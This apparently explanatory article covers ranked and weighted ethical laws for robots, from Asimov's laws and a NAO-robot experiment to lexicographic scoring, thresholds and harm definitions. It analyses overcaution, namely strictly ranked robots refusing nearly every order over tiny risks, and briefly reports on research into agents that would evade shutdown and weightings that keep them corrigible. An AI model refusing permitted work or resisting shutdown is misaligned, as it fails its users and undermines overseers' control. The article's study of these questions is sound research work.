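# Ranked and weighted ethical laws for robots, and their implementation in the Soar cognitive architecture

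## The Three Laws and the parts of a rule-following robot

Some robot designers give a machine a short list of ethical laws, which are rules fixed in advance, such as a ban on injuring people. The designer assigns each law a priority, which determines what the robot does when two laws call for different actions. The priorities can be numerical weights or a strict ranking, in which a lower law counts only when the higher laws leave options tied. The best-known list of this kind is the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in his short story "Runaround", published in March 1942.

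Anyone building such a robot needs to know how priorities settle a conflict between laws, how to define harm so that a program can test for it, and what working robots and programs have shown. Researchers have studied these questions with small laboratory robots, mathematical checks on programs, and Soar, a general software framework for building intelligent agents.

### Asimov's laws and their order

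In paraphrase, the laws are these:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, and must not let a human being come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where doing so conflicts with the First or the Second Law.

The exception clauses in the Second and Third Laws create the ranking. The First Law has no exception, so it always takes priority. The Second applies unless it conflicts with the First, and the Third applies unless it conflicts with either of the others. Without these clauses, the laws wouldn't settle whether a robot should obey an order to walk off a ledge. With the ranking, the robot obeys because obedience outranks self-protection. It refuses an order to push a bystander off the ledge because human safety outranks obedience.

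These pairings are concrete enough to test. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) turned them into a checklist for a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot had to put a person's safety above both orders and its own safety, and orders above its own safety. It also had to protect itself if, and only if, doing so conflicted with neither a person's safety nor an order.

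The First Law contains two duties, not to injure and not to allow harm through inaction, which make very different demands on an engineer. A robot that stays switched off fulfils the first, which only restrains its own movements, but may break the second, which can require it to intervene. Under the second duty, doing nothing is also an option with consequences. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, makes the same point against the proposal that a machine should not act where people disagree about the ethics. It argues that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, citing the debate over active and passive euthanasia.

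In the story "Little Lost Robot", Asimov removes the second duty, which forbids robots to let people come to harm through inaction. Robots in the story work beside people who receive low, harmless doses of radiation. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots. The manufacturer therefore builds a few robots with only the ban on harming people. This solves the practical problem but creates a loophole. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Dropping the weight is harmless while the robot can still catch it, and failing to catch it is only inaction.

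The two duties can also conflict. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a person walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but if it predicts a fall, it may choose to collide with the person, because the fall would be the greater harm. Asimov's ranking can't decide between the collision and the fall, since both come under the First Law. The designer has to supply a measure of how bad each harm is.

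Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. *Robotics Rights and Ethics Rules* (2018) gives its source as the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*. The Zeroth Law adds an exception to the First Law, which had none, so a robot may now injure one person for the good of humanity. It is also much harder to apply. In the novel *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the robot Daneel concedes that one can estimate an injury to a person, who is a concrete object, but that humanity is an abstraction.

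The ranking was not quite so strict in the early stories. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that the laws in those stories behave like forces of varying strength, and that the robot in "Runaround" gets stuck where an order and self-protection balance. Read literally, the exception clauses would prevent this, because any order, even a casual one, would outrank self-protection.

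### Ethical rules inside a machine

Machine ethics is the research field that studies such questions outside fiction. Tolmeijer and colleagues quote an earlier definition of it as the discipline "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". It combines moral philosophy with computer science, and much of it consists of theoretical essays. For their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues looked for papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it, and found 49, covering 48 machines.

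Researchers often sort machines by a scale that the philosopher James Moor proposed. An *ethical-impact agent* affects people without any ethical content in its program. Examples are an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker and, in Dennis and Fisher's *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a fitness tracker that may improve its user's health. An *implicit ethical agent*, such as an aircraft autopilot, is designed to be safe, but its program has no step for weighing right against wrong. An *explicit ethical agent* has such a step, and identifiable ethical premises in its code or reasoning affect what it does. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements and, in Dennis and Fisher's account, set its own criteria of right and wrong. Researchers generally place only humans at this level.

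A robot with ranked laws is an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, though its behaviour may not show this. Suppose two cleaning robots both stop short of a sleeping cat. One stops because an engineer connected a proximity sensor to its brakes. The other predicts that driving on would hurt the cat, finds a law against that, and brakes. Only the second robot has a law that someone could read, move down the list or delete. Neither robot chose its own standards, so Dennis and Fisher hold the developer or deployer responsible for ensuring that an explicit agent's reasoning is ethical. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines what a moral agent is, and they prefer to speak of "ethical machines".

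Ethical robots are also commonly divided by where their ethics comes from. In *top-down encoding*, a designer writes an ethical theory or a list of rules into the program, which applies it to each decision. A bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from data. Hybrids combine the two, for instance by learning how good or bad various outcomes are and then using those values in a theory fixed by the designer. Asimov's laws and their order are a clear example of top-down encoding.

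The main attraction of the top-down approach is that people can inspect the result. Dennis and Fisher note that it is generally easier to verify, because computer scientists have long experience of proving things about programs that manipulate symbols. Supporters also claim that the people a system affects can review and approve its values and their order before anyone switches it on. However, the designer has to foresee the situations in which the rules will apply, which may be feasible in a small arena with two marked locations but is much harder on a street. Kuipers argues that no simple fixed set of rules, whether Asimov's laws or the Ten Commandments, can give adequate guidance in a complex society. He would have robots learn from feedback, as children do.

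### From perception to choice

A law can affect a robot's behaviour only if the robot can connect it to an action it might take. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe an addition to an ordinary robot controller, which they call an Ethical Layer. One module generates alternative behaviours, a second predicts the consequences of each, and a third checks the predictions against a set of ethical rules. The controller then carries out a behaviour or refrains from it, depending on the result. The robot also needs perception before any of this can start, and it is useful to separate the test for violations from the rule that then picks an action. This gives five parts: perception, a list of possible actions, a prediction for each, a test for violations and a rule for choosing an action.

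One experiment in Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 paper shows all five at work. Two small NAO humanoid robots shared a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, and one played a human. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters designated A as dangerous. The "human" told the other robot to go to B, then headed towards A. The Second Law therefore required the other robot to go to B, while the First Law required it to keep the "human" away from A.

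The robot perceived its surroundings through four overhead cameras, which tracked both machines 30 times a second, and speech recognition, which picked up the spoken order. To infer where the human was going, it compared the direction of the human's gaze with the direction of each table and took the table at the smaller angle from the gaze as the goal.

It then listed its options, which were to go to A, to B, or to one of three points along the human's predicted path. It removed any point that the human would reach first.

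The robot ran a short simulation for each remaining option. In the simulation, both machines moved in straight lines at their estimated speeds and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other. The robot therefore predicted that the human would reach the dangerous table if it walked to B, but would stop on the way if it stepped into the human's path.

The program used distance to test for harm. It converted the predicted final distance between the human and table A into a safety value between 0 and 1, and did the same for the robot. It also recorded whether the option would carry out the order.

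Finally, the program combined these values into one desirability score for each option, giving priority to the First Law. If the human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, the score depended on that value alone. Obedience and the robot's own safety counted only above that threshold. The Ethical Layer enforced the best option if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. This margin stopped the robot from switching back and forth because of noise in the measurements.

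The robot disobeyed, walked into the human's path and stopped the human. The cycle ran about once a second, so the robot soon rescored its options. With the danger over, it went to B as ordered.

Ranking the laws is a very small part of this system. A robot that misjudges where someone is heading will guard the wrong table, however well its laws are ordered. Laws also cannot make a robot do something it has no way of doing, and this one could not call out a warning. The experimenters had told it which table was dangerous, and its model of a human consisted of four assumptions, including that people walk in straight lines and like to have their orders followed. Vanderelst and Winfield expect a sufficiently elaborate model of the human to be perhaps the hardest part of an Ethical Layer to build, although they think robots with narrow jobs can manage with narrow models.

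They kept the Ethical Layer separate from the rest of the controller so that it can check each behaviour just before the robot executes it, and so that engineers can examine it without taking the whole robot apart. They add that a designer could, in principle, spread the same functions through the existing controller instead.

A cognitive architecture gives the designer a general framework in which to do either. It consists of machinery for memory, decision and learning that stays the same from task to task, while the knowledge a designer adds changes. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, stresses that such an architecture is not a single algorithm for a specific problem. Soar is a cognitive architecture in which an agent's know-how takes the form of rules that propose, evaluate and carry out actions. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing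 it at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s.

### A test code

Researchers who program Asimov's laws into robots often do so without recommending them. Dennis and Fisher used the laws as a "test code of ethics" despite what they call "obvious shortcomings". Vanderelst and Winfield likewise claim no special status for the laws. They chose them for a demonstration because, unlike utilitarianism and other general theories, the laws deal specifically with how robots should behave towards people.

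The laws suit this purpose because their order lets an experimenter write down the correct behaviour for many conflicts before the robot moves. If the robot then behaves that way, the machinery has implemented the ranking, at least in that situation. This does not show that the ranking is a good one. Dennis and Fisher checked that their program followed the order of the laws, and they say that this did not establish whether the order matched the values of the people concerned.

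Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two early researchers in machine ethics, rejected Asimov's laws as a guide for robots because the laws might conflict. The exception clauses are a fair reply when two different laws conflict, but not when two people are walking towards two holes and the robot can reach only one of them.

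## What ranks and weights do when laws conflict

After a robot has checked its options against its laws, it still has to choose an option. Suppose it gives each option a *violation score* for each law, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the option breaks that law. Scoring harm is hard, but even with perfect scores, the designer has to decide how to combine them.

Engineers of automated cars use the same idea. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method of the self-driving car company nuTonomy, in which a rule is a function that assigns a degree of violation to every possible course of events. The method doesn't class any outcome as impossible or forbidden, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car must still take the least terrible one.

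### Strict ranking and the weighted sum

Under strict ranking, the robot chooses the option with the lowest violation score on the highest law, and uses each lower law only to break ties on the laws above it. Mathematicians call this *lexicographic order* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

Under a weighted sum, the designer gives each law a priority weight. For each option, the robot multiplies each law's violation score by its weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the smallest total.

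Ranking and weighting can disagree even when they use the same laws in the same order. For example, a home robot might have laws against harm, disobedience and damage to itself, weighted 100, 10 and 1. A user with diabetes orders a sweet drink. Serving it would do slight harm, scored 0.05, while refusing would disobey the order completely, scored 1.

| Option | Harm (weight 100) | Disobedience (weight 10) | Damage to robot (weight 1) | Weighted total |
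|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the drink | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The weighted robot serves the drink because 5 is less than 10. The strictly ranked robot refuses because 0 is less than 0.05, and it does not use the other columns.

Weights determine how much harm the robot will accept to avoid disobeying. Here, one complete act of disobedience counts as much as a harm score of 0.1. If a harm score of 1 means death, the robot will carry out an order that does any harm less than a tenth as bad, a rule few designers would want to state explicitly. The ranked robot makes no such trade, but it overrules an adult about even a single drink. If the user's blood sugar is low, they may need the drink, in which case the harm score is wrong and neither ranks nor weights correct it.

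### The balance in "Runaround"

Asimov's "Runaround" works as an early thought experiment about weights. On Mercury, a man sends the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. He gives the order casually, so the Second Law has little weight. Because Speedy is expensive, his makers strengthened his Third Law. The danger grows as Speedy approaches the pool. At a certain distance the two laws cancel out, and he circles the pool.

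A weighted sum reproduces this behaviour. Let *x* be the fraction of the way to the pool that the robot covers, and suppose that disobedience scores 1 − *x* and danger scores *x*². With weights of 10 for obedience and 1 for self-protection, the total keeps falling until the robot reaches the pool, so it fetches the selenium. If the order is weaker and self-protection stronger, so that both weights are 2, the total is 2 at the base, 1.5 halfway and 2 at the pool. The robot therefore stops halfway, exposed to some danger but without the selenium. A robot that strictly ranked obedience above self-protection would go all the way, because disobedience is lowest at the pool.

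The problem is partly due to the disobedience score, which counts half a journey as partial obedience. If only a completed delivery counted as obedience, stopping halfway would score worse than staying at the base. But some conflicts do have a sensible compromise, and a weighted sum can find it. For example, a car passing a cyclist can move partly out of its lane.

In the story, one of the men frees Speedy by walking into danger himself, which triggers the much stronger First Law. Adjustable strengths can also be misused. On Robohub, Kuipers recalls that in "Escape!" the robopsychologist Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a machine can design a space drive that temporarily kills its pilots.

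### Weights that reproduce a ranking

A designer can make the weights so unequal that the weighted sum always agrees with the strict ranking. Suppose options A and B tie on every law above a certain one, and A does better on that law. A's advantage there is at least the law's weight times the smallest possible difference between two scores. In the worst case, A then scores 1 on every lower law and B scores 0, so A loses the sum of all the lower weights. A is therefore certain to win if, for that law,

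weight × smallest possible difference > sum of all lower weights.

If the scores come in steps of 0.05 and the third law has a weight of 1, the second weight must exceed 20, because 0.05 times that weight must exceed 1. The first weight must exceed 20 times the sum of the other two. If the second weight is 21, the first must exceed 440. The original weights of 100, 10 and 1 fail both conditions, but 441, 21 and 1 meet them. With these weights, serving the drink has a penalty of 22.05 and refusing has a penalty of 21, so the weighted robot also refuses.

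Each additional law multiplies the largest weight by about 21, so with ten laws the top weight would have to exceed 750 billion. Rules that a robot can only keep or break are much easier to handle, because the smallest difference is then 1 and each weight need only be a little more than double the one below it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses such weights, which grow exponentially with a rule's priority, and sets the base at 2.01 in an example with two rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also represents a ranked list as a weighted sum of rule violations. These conversions are useful because many planning and learning methods can optimise only a single number.

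The condition also depends on the lower scores having a maximum. If the robot added a point for every order it had ever ignored, enough ignored orders would outweigh an injury.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that should accept correction and shutdown. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores: deference to humans, preservation of the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and ordinary task reward. Truthfulness scores either +1 or −1, so telling the truth gains 2. The low-impact score spans 1, and task reward lies between −*B* and *B*, where *B* is a constant. Twice the weight of truthfulness must therefore exceed the weight of low impact plus 2*B* times the weight of task reward. If this inequality and two similar ones hold, Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round shutdown game is to wait for the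 human, leave the switch alone and tell the truth, and only then to pursue the task.

That proof assumes exact scores. For scores the agent has learned from data, Nayebi proves only an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The limit rises with the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and falls as the margins in the inequalities widen.

If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, there is no smallest difference, and no finite weights will work in every case. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace this to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who drops this axiom and keeps the others can still maximise expected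 utility, but each outcome then has a list of utilities instead of one, and the person compares the lists lexicographically. Strict ranking is therefore consistent, but it requires giving up continuity and accepting the consequences.

### Small risks

Shakerinava and colleagues state the consequence as their own axiom, Safety First. Under this axiom, any gamble with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe gamble.

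This is a serious defect in a household robot. Suppose a user asks for a cup of tea, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the robot will spill it on someone and cause an injury that scores 1. The expected harm is 0.001 if the robot brings the tea and 0 if it stays where it is, so the strictly ranked robot stays. It would refuse almost any order, because moving around people always carries some risk. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the penalty is 0.1 for bringing the tea and 10 for refusing, so the weighted robot brings it.

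The First Law's ban on harmful inaction helps only when staying put is also dangerous, for instance if the user needs medicine. For ordinary errands, the robot never applies the Second Law. Exact ties on the First Law are also rare when a robot calculates harm from noisy measurements, so the lower laws may have almost no effect.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested strict ranking in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They use Asimov's laws to explain why a single reward may not be enough. In one simulated test, a program had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10 percent chance at each step of moving in a random direction. The safest program, a ranked learner called LDQN, earned no reward. This looks like the small-risk problem in practice.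 However, two other ranked learners earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the unranked programs, so ranking alone can't explain LDQN's result.

Skalse and colleagues also found the opposite failure at a simulated road junction. None of the programs learned to collide much less often than one that acted at random, but the ranked learners still improved on their second objective, reaching the destination. The researchers call this failing gracefully. A robot with ranked laws that failed this way would get better at following orders without ever learning to avoid harm.

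Strict priorities can work in a machine with a narrow job. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Its requirements, in order, were "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so its main task came last. When a crash is imminent and a human pilot would already have acted, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. Doing nothing is nearly always the right choice for this system because a pilot is already flying the aircraft, but a home robot has no such default.

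### Thresholds and cycles

The usual repair is a threshold below which the robot ignores differences in harm and moves on to the next law. This also makes sense when measurements are unreliable. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer treats two applicants as equally bright if their IQ scores are within 3 points, and then hires the more experienced one.

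Tversky showed that this sensible rule can produce a cycle. His example also applies to the drinks robot. Suppose the user orders a large sweet drink, and the robot, which ignores differences in harm of 0.05 or less, could serve an ordinary one instead.

| Option | Harm | Disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Large drink | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ordinary drink | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

Serving the large drink beats serving the ordinary one, because the robot ignores the difference in harm and serving the large drink is more obedient. Serving the ordinary drink beats refusing for the same reason. But refusing beats serving the large drink, because a 0.10 difference in harm is over the threshold, so every option loses to another one.

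If the robot compares two options at a time and keeps the winner, the result depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with the two drinks, it refuses to serve either. If it starts with the ordinary drink and refusing, it serves the large drink. If it starts with the large drink and refusing, it serves the ordinary one.

Tversky also reported cycles in the choices of six of eight students, whom he had selected because their earlier choices suggested such cycles. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data and more than 20 other studies and finds no unambiguous evidence of such cycles in people or animals. The robot's cycle follows from the arithmetic, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

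A robot can avoid the cycle by comparing every option with the least harmful one available. It keeps all options whose harm scores are within the threshold of the lowest score, then picks the most obedient of those. Skalse and colleagues use a filter of this type. In the example, the lowest harm score is 0, so the large drink drops out and the robot serves the ordinary one. But if refusing is impossible, the lowest harm score becomes 0.05, the large drink is back within the threshold, and the robot serves that instead. Removing refusal, an option the robot would not have chosen, makes its choice worse.

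To prove that their learner ends up with the strictly ranked optimum, Skalse and colleagues need the filter's tolerance to be smaller than the smallest true difference in value between any two actions. Designers generally can't know that difference in advance. A tolerance that small can absorb errors in the learner's estimates, but it is too small to cover any real difference in risk. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) criticise earlier threshold methods for lacking theoretical guarantees and sometimes failing to reach the goal. They propose fixes and an alternative algorithm.

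A fixed limit on harm is simpler. The robot treats all harm below the limit as zero and then applies the strict ranking. This can't produce a cycle, because each option's adjusted score stays the same regardless of the alternatives. Vanderelst and Winfield's NAO robot used a similar rule, counting obedience only when the human's predicted safety was above 0.75. The drawback is that a tiny change in a score near the limit can reverse the decision. Small risks also add up. A robot that ignores a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury on each of 1,000 independent errands has about a 63 percent chance of injuring someone at least once.

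### The case for each method

With strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how much disobedience is worth how much injury. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers automated driving, notes that engineers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing a car's objectives and find the weights hard to tune by hand. It presents strict ranking, or lexicographic order, as a way around this. Its example is a driving program with four ranked goals: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. But each goal has a threshold, so the designer still has to choose numbers.

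A second argument for ranking is that no amount of benefit under lower-ranked laws can justify violating the top one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply this to shutdown in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. An agent that simply maximises expected utility will evade a shutdown instruction if finishing its task is worth enough, so they give the instruction lexical priority, which makes it infinitely more important than the task.

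Shakerinava and colleagues caution that ranking suits only objectives that nobody should trade off, and that such cases may be rare in practice. Obeying a shutdown instruction is a promising candidate for the top law. While nobody asks the agent to shut down, its ordinary options can tie on that law, and the agent can choose between them by how well they serve its task. Options rarely tie on harm, because nearly every action involves a slightly different amount of it. Strict ranking therefore works best when the agent's options usually tie on the top law.

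The argument for weights is that they let a robot accept a trivial risk for an important order and refuse the same risk for a whim, provided that the disobedience score reflects the order's importance. However, the result then depends on the exact numbers. If the designer had scored the sweet drink at 0.12 for harm instead of 0.05, the weighted robot would have refused it. The strictly ranked robot would have refused it either way, because when outcomes are certain, its choice depends only on which scores are larger, not on how much larger they are.

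Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, studied programs that draw tentative conclusions from conflicting criteria. They adapted the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once, and concluded that one can't expect much improvement on rigid lexicographic priority. Their result applies to criteria that only put options in order. A weighted sum avoids it by also using the size of each difference, but then someone has to decide how a unit of harm compares with a unit of disobedience.

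### Conflicts within one rank

Some conflicts involve only one law, as with the two people walking towards two holes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), which applies Asimov's laws to cars, also warns of such conflicts. If both options break the First Law equally and also tie on the lower laws, the ranking doesn't determine which to choose.

The three laws and their ranking don't determine how to combine harm to several people. Suppose one option injures one person with a harm score of 0.6, and another injures two people with a score of 0.4 each. A robot that minimises total harm would choose the first option, because 0.6 is less than 0.8, but one that minimises the worst injury to any one person would choose the second, because 0.4 is less than 0.6.

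Rulebooks, as Censi and colleagues call their ordered sets of rules, allow for this. Two rules can differ in rank, share a rank, or be *incomparable*, meaning that the designer has not ordered them. Engineers may merge rules of the same rank into one by adding their violations with positive weights, so a rulebook can use strict ranking between groups and weights within a group. Shared ranks would be common in practice. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

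Another way to settle a conflict within one rule is to split the rule in two. Censi and colleagues tried this in a planning test for a research car. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. With a single rule against collisions, scored by speed at impact, the planner swerved the car into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The engineers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

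Splitting the rule gave the planner a clear answer, but only because the engineers had decided that fault mattered more than speed. Censi and colleagues think engineers should not make such decisions, and that priorities concerning safety and liability belong in regulations set after public debate.

Incomparable rules can leave several options, none better than the others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on automated driving that shares its main title with the work of Shakerinava and colleagues, handles such partial rankings in reinforcement learning. Its algorithm starts with the most important objectives and passes only undecided pairs of actions down to the next level. No lower objective can overturn a decision made higher up, and at least one action always remains. If several remain, the program still needs a way to choose one.

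Even an arbitrary choice can be better than none. In Doyle and Wellman's version of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food but also prefers apples to hay, and the hay is close while the apples are far away. Either meal would keep the donkey alive, but if it refuses to decide until its preferences agree, it starves. A robot between two people in danger is in a similar position. It also has to stick to its choice, because if it keeps changing direction it may reach neither of them.

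## Defining harm so that a machine can test for it

Ranked and weighted laws both need a violation score for harm, but "harm" on its own is too vague to program. Suppose a man asks his home robot to bring a ladder so that he can clean the gutters. He might fall, or he might drop a tool on a neighbour, so the designer has to decide whose injuries count. Most people who climb ladders aren't hurt, so the designer also has to decide how likely an injury must be before the law applies. Years of climbing could ruin the man's back, so the designer has to decide how far ahead the robot should look. If the robot refuses, the man may stand on a chair instead and fall. Whether the robot then harmed him depends on whether omissions count and on what the test compares the outcome with.

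### Conditions that a plan must not break

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn Asimov's idea into something a planning program could check. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. Some of their agents were "softbots", programs that act on a computer's files much as a robot acts on objects in a room. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

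They considered giving the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how good it is. In the worst case, though, the agent would have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They settled for an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies two kinds of constraint:

- *dont-disturb(C)*: if condition C is true at the start, it must still be true after every step of the plan.
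- *restore(C)*: if condition C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

C can contain a variable. "File *f* is compressed", for instance, gives a separate condition for each file on the disk.

Both constraints use the starting state as their reference point. If a user wants nobody else to read his files, and one file is already readable, the agent doesn't have to fix that file, only avoid making others readable. Using this reference point also means that a set of *dont-disturb* constraints can never be contradictory, because a plan with no steps satisfies them all. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold throughout some period, no algorithm can always determine whether a set is consistent.

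*Dont-disturb* strictly outranks the user's goal, which strictly outranks *restore*. The softbot therefore refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it can't carry out an order otherwise. The top two levels correspond to Asimov's First and Second Laws, but the third is tidiness, whereas Asimov's Third Law is self-protection.

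### The file with no backup

In the disk example, the user sets a constraint that every file must be either on tape or still on the disk. To free space, the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to a plan, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting paper.tex would break the constraint because the file isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs.

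1. *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. Here the effect is that paper.tex no longer exists. It existed at the start, so this repair fails.
2. *Confront.* Some actions have a harmful effect only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent. If a clean-up command deleted drafts only when a particular setting was on, the planner could switch the setting off first. The plain delete command has no such condition, so this fails too.
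3. *Evade.* The planner makes another part of the protected condition true, so that the effect no longer breaks it. It can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it.
4. *Refuse.* The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to free space.

The softbot can therefore archive the file or leave it alone. Refusing an action is much milder than refusing an order, because the planner may find another file that is already on tape. The softbot refuses the order only when the planner finds no alternative.

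The test is fast. Its running time grows with *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts the action changes and *c* is the number of terms in the constraint. Testing an action with five effects against a constraint with two terms takes about ten comparisons. The number of plans the planner must examine is harder to predict. Ruling out actions can shorten the search, but it can also force the planner to search much further for a safe plan, or to search forever.

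For *restore*, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because if the planner picks an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, it won't go back and try another that would also reach the goal. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they attributed this to most actions on a computer or in a kitchen being easy to undo.

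### Where protected conditions fall short

The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has entirely predictable effects. These assumptions hold fairly well for a softbot working alone on a disk, but not for a robot in a home. If the robot's actions had uncertain effects, nearly all of them might break some protected condition, and a robot with strictly ranked laws would again refuse to fetch tea. If other things could also change the world, the formal test would count it as a violation when a person tripped over her own feet and was hurt during the plan, because it checks only whether "she is uninjured" is still true, not whether the robot caused the injury.

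The planner also counts only violations of its listed conditions as harm. It protects files because someone wrote a condition about files, and it would leave the oil slick on the highway unless someone had written one to protect the road. Weld and Etzioni don't claim to have found the right definition, and they end with a list of problems. One is limiting the use of resources. Making an omelette breaks some eggs, which no clean-up can restore, so the agent should break as few as possible. But finding the plan that uses the fewest may again mean examining every plan. The planner can't accept a small breach to achieve something important, because a protected condition is either true or false. Weld and Etzioni also ask how an agent could handle such trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods they had avoided.

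Weld and Etzioni briefly discuss people who endanger themselves. They call an agent *vigilant* if it stops a person from harming herself, and they regard the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?" as a primitive form of vigilance. They suggest that a designer could extend the constraints by specifying whether they cover the actions of the agent, a user called Sam, or everyone. But they note that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might start tidying up while Sam is still working. They expect that users would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. With incomplete information, it might also reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent, so it probably wouldn't fetch the ladder for the man with the gutters.

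### What would have happened otherwise

A different approach, which philosophers have long discussed, is to count an action as harming someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made this definition computable by comparing the action with a *default action*, which the user of the definition has to choose. The harm is the person's utility under the default action minus her actual utility, or zero if she is no worse off. To judge an action in advance, the agent averages this harm over the possible outcomes.

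Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The figures below apply their percentages to 100 patients.

| | Cured by treatment | Treatment has no effect | Killed by treatment | Total survivors | Killed who would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 60 | 40, of whom 20 die | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

A program that counts survivors can't choose between the treatments. If the default action is "no treatment", the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. The survivor totals are equal because the second treatment also rescues more patients who would otherwise have died, 40 instead of 30. Richens and colleagues let a designer subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a weight, from the expected utility. With a weight of 1, the treatments score 0.8 and 0.7, so the program picks the first.

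They also applied the method to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so the agent needs a causal model to estimate the outcome it can't observe. A robot with a simulator could run each option and the default action under the same chance events, then compare the results. This is more work than scoring the predicted outcome alone, but Richens and colleagues argue that it's necessary. They prove that if an objective depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in the environment will make it favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Most of the violation scores described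 so far are of this type. However, the theorem doesn't show that a given robot is likely to encounter such a change.

### The choice of baseline

In this method, the amount of harm depends on the default action, even when the outcome is the same. Suppose that Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, and that Bob's utility is 1 with clubs and 0 without. If Alice is a friend who was merely thinking about a present, the natural default is to give him nothing. Her action matches the default, so the harm is 0. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so the harm is 1.

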